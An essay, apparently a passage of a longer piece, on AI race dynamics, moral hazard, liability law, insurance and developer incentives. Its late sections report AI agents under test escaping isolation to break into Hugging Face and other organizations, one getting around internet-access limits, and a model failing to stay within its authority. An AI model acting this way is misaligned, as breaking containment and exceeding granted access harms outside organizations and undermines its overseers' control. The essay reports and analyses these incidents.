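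The first 20 points of risk are not moral hazard on his part, because he would face them even if he stopped. The other two points are moral hazard, because they cost everyone else $1,600 trillion on average, at the earlier price of $10 million a life, and he counts only $200 million of it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has suggested that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Even if he is right, his taking part could still add to the danger.

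*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI works without disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team, whichever one causes it. All the teams have the same level of "enmity," which is how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, they mind it as much as a disaster.

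Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and giving up all safety would make up for the largest possible gap in skill. Both teams then choose a safety level of one half, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. If one team cut its safety by another percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point, but this gain is worth only half a point because half of all wins end in disaster. The cut would also make disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

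With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the two original teams know each other's skill, the chance rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has reason to cut corners. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance is zero. These figures come from putting simple numbers into the formulas and aren't forecasts.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger portion on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains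 on the website of the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The number of firms also affects which policies help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make the race safer, because each firm can do more safety work. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down, which may leave all of them better off. For the same reason, a company may sincerely want regulation that binds everyone, yet keep racing as long as there is none.

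### Does stopping make anyone safer?

Tan goes further and argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow a race that is already under way. Suppose launching an AI costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each of two rivals would lose 100 in a disaster. The winner takes the whole prize. A developer without a rival would launch only for a prize above 37.5. A developer with a rival would launch for any prize above 12.5, because it expects the rival to launch if it doesn't, and it would lose 100 in a disaster either way. If each would lose 200 instead, the first threshold rises to 62.5 and the second stays at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region."

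He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive. There, the more destructive a war would be, the more reason each side has to wait.

A developer who thinks his own system is safer than his rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose he puts his chance of avoiding disaster at 90 percent and his rival's at 80. Launching first then reduces his expected loss by 10 if he would lose 100 in a disaster, and by 20 if he would lose 200, so the more he fears the catastrophe, the more reason he has to launch first. If he is right that his system is safer, he also protects everyone else, which is the opposite of moral hazard, and if he is wrong, his mistake is overconfidence.

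According to Tan, a penalty would slow the race if it fell only on the developer who launched, who could avoid it by waiting. With two rivals, the penalty would have to be twice what each would lose in the disaster. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, so he suggests that developers deposit a smaller sum in advance and lose it if they launch without a safety certificate. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed 40 percent of the prize, neither rival would launch for a prize below 62.5, the level at which launching starts to benefit them as a pair.

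Tan's conclusion depends on his assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion by assuming that one country's restraint can lower the risk. In their model, each of two countries can race toward superintelligence or pause to make its systems safe. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses may still win later, without that risk.

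In one version of the model, the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races, because its own pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. The fear of dying can therefore stop a race, but only if pausing makes death less likely.

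Roussel and colleagues' paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the reasoning doesn't depend on who makes it, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a simpler model. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, two rivals can both be content to stop once the risk exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Even then, both could keep racing because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

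None of these models has been tested on the decisions of real developers.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers with no selfish motives could take too much risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best for everyone.

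Suppose ten laboratories could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 65 percent, and with 50 laboratories it is more than 99 percent. In a 2016 response to the paper, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong begins by comparing this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

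Fear of death doesn't restrain the leader of the laboratory that goes ahead, because he is the one who thinks the technology is safe. This is not moral hazard, since the laboratory would go ahead even if it had to bear all the harm. The case is different if he thinks the technology is safe because he stands to make a fortune from it, just as loan officers rated loans safer when they were paid more for approving them.

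Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. If the ten laboratories went ahead only when at least six of them judged the technology safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65 percent to about one in 7,000. The improvement would be smaller if the laboratories all relied on the same flawed research, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Such a rule can also block a good idea that most people wrongly reject. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle.

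## What do AI companies and their leaders stand to lose from a catastrophe?

An AI disaster that killed a million people would probably leave the developer's executives alive and its shareholders facing claims for damages. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, such as one that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing one by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. These estimates are opinions, and the study's definition of catastrophe also includes harms that nobody can price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

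The same experts thought that AI users and the public were most exposed to these risks, and developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. Strictly, the mismatch is an externality, and it becomes moral hazard only if developers take less care because the harm falls on other people.

### What the companies could pay

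Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a claim that size themselves, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. In mid-2025 Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might go bankrupt too, unless investors were willing to put in more money after the disaster.

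Both companies have since become much richer, and either could now probably survive a $20 billion claim. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year.

But a company's valuation overstates what victims could collect, because most of it reflects profits that investors expect from future models. A disaster that led governments to restrict those models would destroy much of that value just as the claims arrived. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, and even the full $1.4 trillion would cover only a seventh of that. These companies could therefore pay for far more harm than small Texas drillers could before becoming judgment-proof, but the worst disasters would still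 cost much more than they could pay.

### What a court could make them pay

A developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, as Lawfare explains. If it carelessly develops, stores or releases a model that injures people or damages property, those harmed can sue. No American law exempts software from this duty, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The duty can also apply when a criminal misuses the model, a case that RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* also covers.

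Victims would have to prove that the developer was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that this is hard when developers reveal little about how they work. It is also hard if a model escapes or is stolen before outsiders have seen it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that courts treat some malfunctions as themselves evidence of carelessness. If a model urged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could infer negligence, or the judge could make the developer disprove it.

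Victims would have to prove that an AI company's carelessness caused their loss. Suppose a criminal attacks a power grid with help from three companies' models and a published manual. Each company can argue that the attack would have succeeded without its model. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a business that loses a week's sales in the blackout may recover nothing.

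The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would not require proof of carelessness to hold AI companies liable for harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

Ramakrishnan objects that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model that finds security flaws would earn its developer $100 million, save other companies $500 million by helping them repair their systems, and help criminals do $200 million of damage. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $100 million, so it wouldn't release the model. He also doubts that courts could clearly define "abnormally dangerous" abilities, since the same model can find flaws for both defenders and attackers.

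His other objection concerns harm that the developer can't pay for. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his figures, show each program's cost plus the average loss, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to a developer that is always liable |
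|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. If a negligence rule excused any developer that had adopted the advanced program, the developer would choose that one, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the basic program plus its expected liability. With these figures, a negligence rule wouldn't encourage the comprehensive program, although Ramakrishnan expects it to. Even if spending $200 million removed all liability, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk its $5 billion. Only a developer with more than $30 billion would choose the comprehensive program.

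Weil argues that negligence law has a gap because if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, a court can't name the precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. This partly supports his view, but the cases so far concern harm to individuals, and a developer facing a trillion-dollar claim might try any defense it had.

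Neither rule works for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. Weil proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could insure, and a 10 percent chance of causing a similar accident that does $100 million of harm. The expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages after the smaller accident, the developer would have a 10 percent chance of paying it, which is also an expected $1 billion.

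The proposal fits the problem well, but it applies only after a smaller accident, and a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that had never happened. The punitive award in this example might also be unconstitutional, because it is a hundred times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few such awards could be ten or more times the compensation.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. A company that tests a model thoroughly creates a record of what it knew, which victims' lawyers can use to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on the developers to discover the risks. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that regulators or independent experts have to check the models before anything goes wrong.

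### Fines, audits and a proposed shield

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three. The table also includes the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

| | In force | Largest fine | Yearly outside audit |
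|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | No |

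A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.2 billion, which is a serious deterrent if the authorities are willing to impose it. The American fines can't do much to discourage a profitable risk, so these laws will have to work mainly by making companies disclose information. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, probably goes furthest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the law's audit rule as the first of its kind. The auditors must be competent and free of conflicts of interest.

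None of the three state laws gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. The liability provision was the bill's most controversial part, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 is its weaker successor.

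The European Union withdrew a plan for special AI liability rules in 2025, but its new rules on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software, including AI. Victims won't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove. The rules cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not a company's purely financial losses.

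Another Illinois bill would have reduced developers' liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected developers from claims over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A developer would have qualified only if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

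OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that intent does not usually matter under the law when an activity is highly dangerous.

Under the bill's threshold, a careless developer could have owed less for a worse accident. If its model did $900 million of property damage, it could have owed all of it, but if the damage reached $1.1 billion, it could have owed nothing. Under limited liability and the nuclear cap, a company still pays up to the limit.

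### What insurers will cover

Insurance that businesses already have probably covers most AI accidents so far, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy. Trout expects that to change as insurers add exclusions for AI. Other insurers, including Munich Re, Chubb and several startups, have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but these cover small and medium-sized accidents. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover many of the disasters that worry experts.

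Trout wants the state to make the largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they own together. He no longer thinks the main reason for such a rule is that developers couldn't pay for the harm. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for customers, the founders' overconfidence, and the fact that one company's safety research also benefits its rivals.

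A shared insurer could pay for research that no single developer would fund, and it would have less reason to skip a safety test to beat a competitor. Nuclear operators began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island, although they already had liability insurance and a duty to help pay for one another's accidents. Trout hopes AI developers can start before they have a similar accident.

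The plan's weakness is its $20 billion limit. Like the insurer of a virus laboratory, the shared insurer would have reason to prevent a disaster, but little reason to care whether it did $20 billion of harm or fifty times as much. Trout replies that precautions against smaller disasters should also help against larger ones. That seems likely for theft and misuse, but is harder to judge for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to behave badly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he says it did not fund the research.

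### Who inside a company would lose

Many people at AI companies, including some who judge whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose an evaluator has $5 million in shares. She thinks a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would make the shares worthless, and she expects their price to fall by 5 percent if the company delays the model. Releasing it would cost her $50,000 on average, compared with $250,000 for delaying it. Her shares give her a financial reason to approve any model that she considers less than 5 percent likely to ruin the company.

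One proposal is to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Suppose a company pays a thousand technical employees $900,000 a year each, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares with cash would cost $600 million a year for all of them, but only $30 million for 50 evaluators. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to reject the proposal.

A better objection is that a warning is more credible if the person giving it loses money by doing so. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who is paid the same way they are. In September 2026, NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had quit before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill everyone. It would have been hard to accuse him of giving that warning for money. But a company that relies on such warnings will hear only from people willing to lose money, so cash pay still looks like the better default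 for those who make the decision.

Shareholdings are a less useful guide to what the leaders stand to lose. Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so he had no personal stake to lose if the company's value fell. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces what they can gain for themselves, but they still need to make the money before they can give it away. These leaders may also care more about power, fame and a place in history than about money, and no pay scheme can take those back.

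Leaders can also face lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, have sued OpenAI and Altman. They claim that a chatbot encouraged their son and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. The second allegation also appears in other suits, according to Ramakrishnan. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. Even if the family wins, the company or its insurer may pay on Altman's behalf, as usually happens with directors. The three state laws fine the developer, not its executives.

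### Could a developer become too important to fail?

The state might also bear part of the loss. Trout says this requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry important enough for the government to want to save it. He thinks AI already meets the first condition and is moving toward the second, since both American parties now treat it as vital to the economy and national security.

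At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance the company's computing equipment. After criticism, she said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen published around the same time, he said he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort for AI, though he didn't expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power.

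These statements can all be sincere. A company may not want a rescue but still expect that the government would have to step in. As with the banks, the beliefs of creditors and investors matter more than what the company asks for.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place. This is more convincing than a promise alone, since it gives the government a reason to keep its word. It would be less convincing if several developers failed together, or if the armed forces and hospitals depended on one company's models and couldn't quickly switch.

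A rescue might not help the people who took the risk, because the government could save the models and data centers while wiping out the shareholders. A rescue also isn't the most likely response to every disaster. Trout points out that an accident that turned the public against AI could instead lead to harsh regulation, as happened with nuclear power, and a company has more reason to be careful if it expects to be shut down than if it expects to be saved.

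### When agents under test broke into other organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests the company had set up incorrectly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

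The organizations had not agreed to any of this. They had to work out what the agents had reached, repair their systems and warn anyone affected. Unless the developers reimburse them, those costs are an externality. The organizations might struggle to recover the money in court because their losses were mostly financial. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the attack evidently did not ruin the company, but the price doesn't show how much the attack cost it.

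OpenAI lost time and drew a Senate investigation. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, though Axios reported that this had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Investors do not seem to have been badly frightened. In September, OpenAI was seeking a valuation well above the $852 billion it had reached in March, although investors might not agree to it, and other news could have offset the effect of the attack.

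Moral hazard may explain the poor isolation, since the developers learned from these tests while outsiders bore part of the danger. But the tests also help protect outsiders by revealing what a model can do before its release. If a company believed its agents were safely isolated, it would have seen little danger to anyone, and the poor isolation would have been a mistake rather than a result of moral hazard. An investigator could check whether each developer protected its own most valuable systems more carefully than other people's during such tests. If its own systems had much better protection against the same agents, moral hazard would be the more likely explanation.

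These incidents are also the kind of smaller accident that Weil's proposal relies on. A court could use the breach of one company to estimate the chance of an attack on a hospital or a power grid, and set the damages accordingly.

### Why the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after these incidents. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. If developers cared only about harm to themselves, and lost little from the incidents, one might expect them to have carried on as before.

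OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training, testing and other work that let its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on September 20, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that probed American government websites over the summer. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

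The companies gave something up through this restraint, since a few months' lead is valuable in their race, and that counts against the view that they have nothing to lose. It is weaker evidence that they give full weight to harm to others, because an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product, and the customers who would suffer from it can switch to a competitor. Trout expects competition to make companies careful about this kind of fault, but much less careful about rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers.

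The law may also have contributed. Before July, a developer could say that it hadn't expected its agents to break out, but after that, carrying on unchanged would have invited punitive damages for ignoring a known danger. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks OpenAI's support for California's safety law could help it reassure regulators and investors after the attack, while also hindering competitors. The companies' concern may also have been sincere, since people who believe their work could kill everyone have an obvious reason to stop when their models start attacking strangers.

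Anthropic's policies suggest that its restraint depends partly on its rivals. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

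Those evaluators could help because, as Holmstrom argued, even imperfect information about conduct is useful when the outcome depends partly on luck. How much they help will depend on who pays them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish a warning against the company's wishes. The commitment is voluntary, as is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, which promises outside auditors but has no legal force.

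None of these events is a controlled test of moral hazard. The companies chose when to pause. The attacks brought publicity, investigations and new information about the models all at once, and every similar developer was affected by at least one of these. Illinois may eventually offer a better comparison, because its audits will apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. If the audits make developers more careful, those just above that threshold should become safer than those just below it. But only a few companies train models of this size, and the ones that could do the most damage are already far above the threshold.
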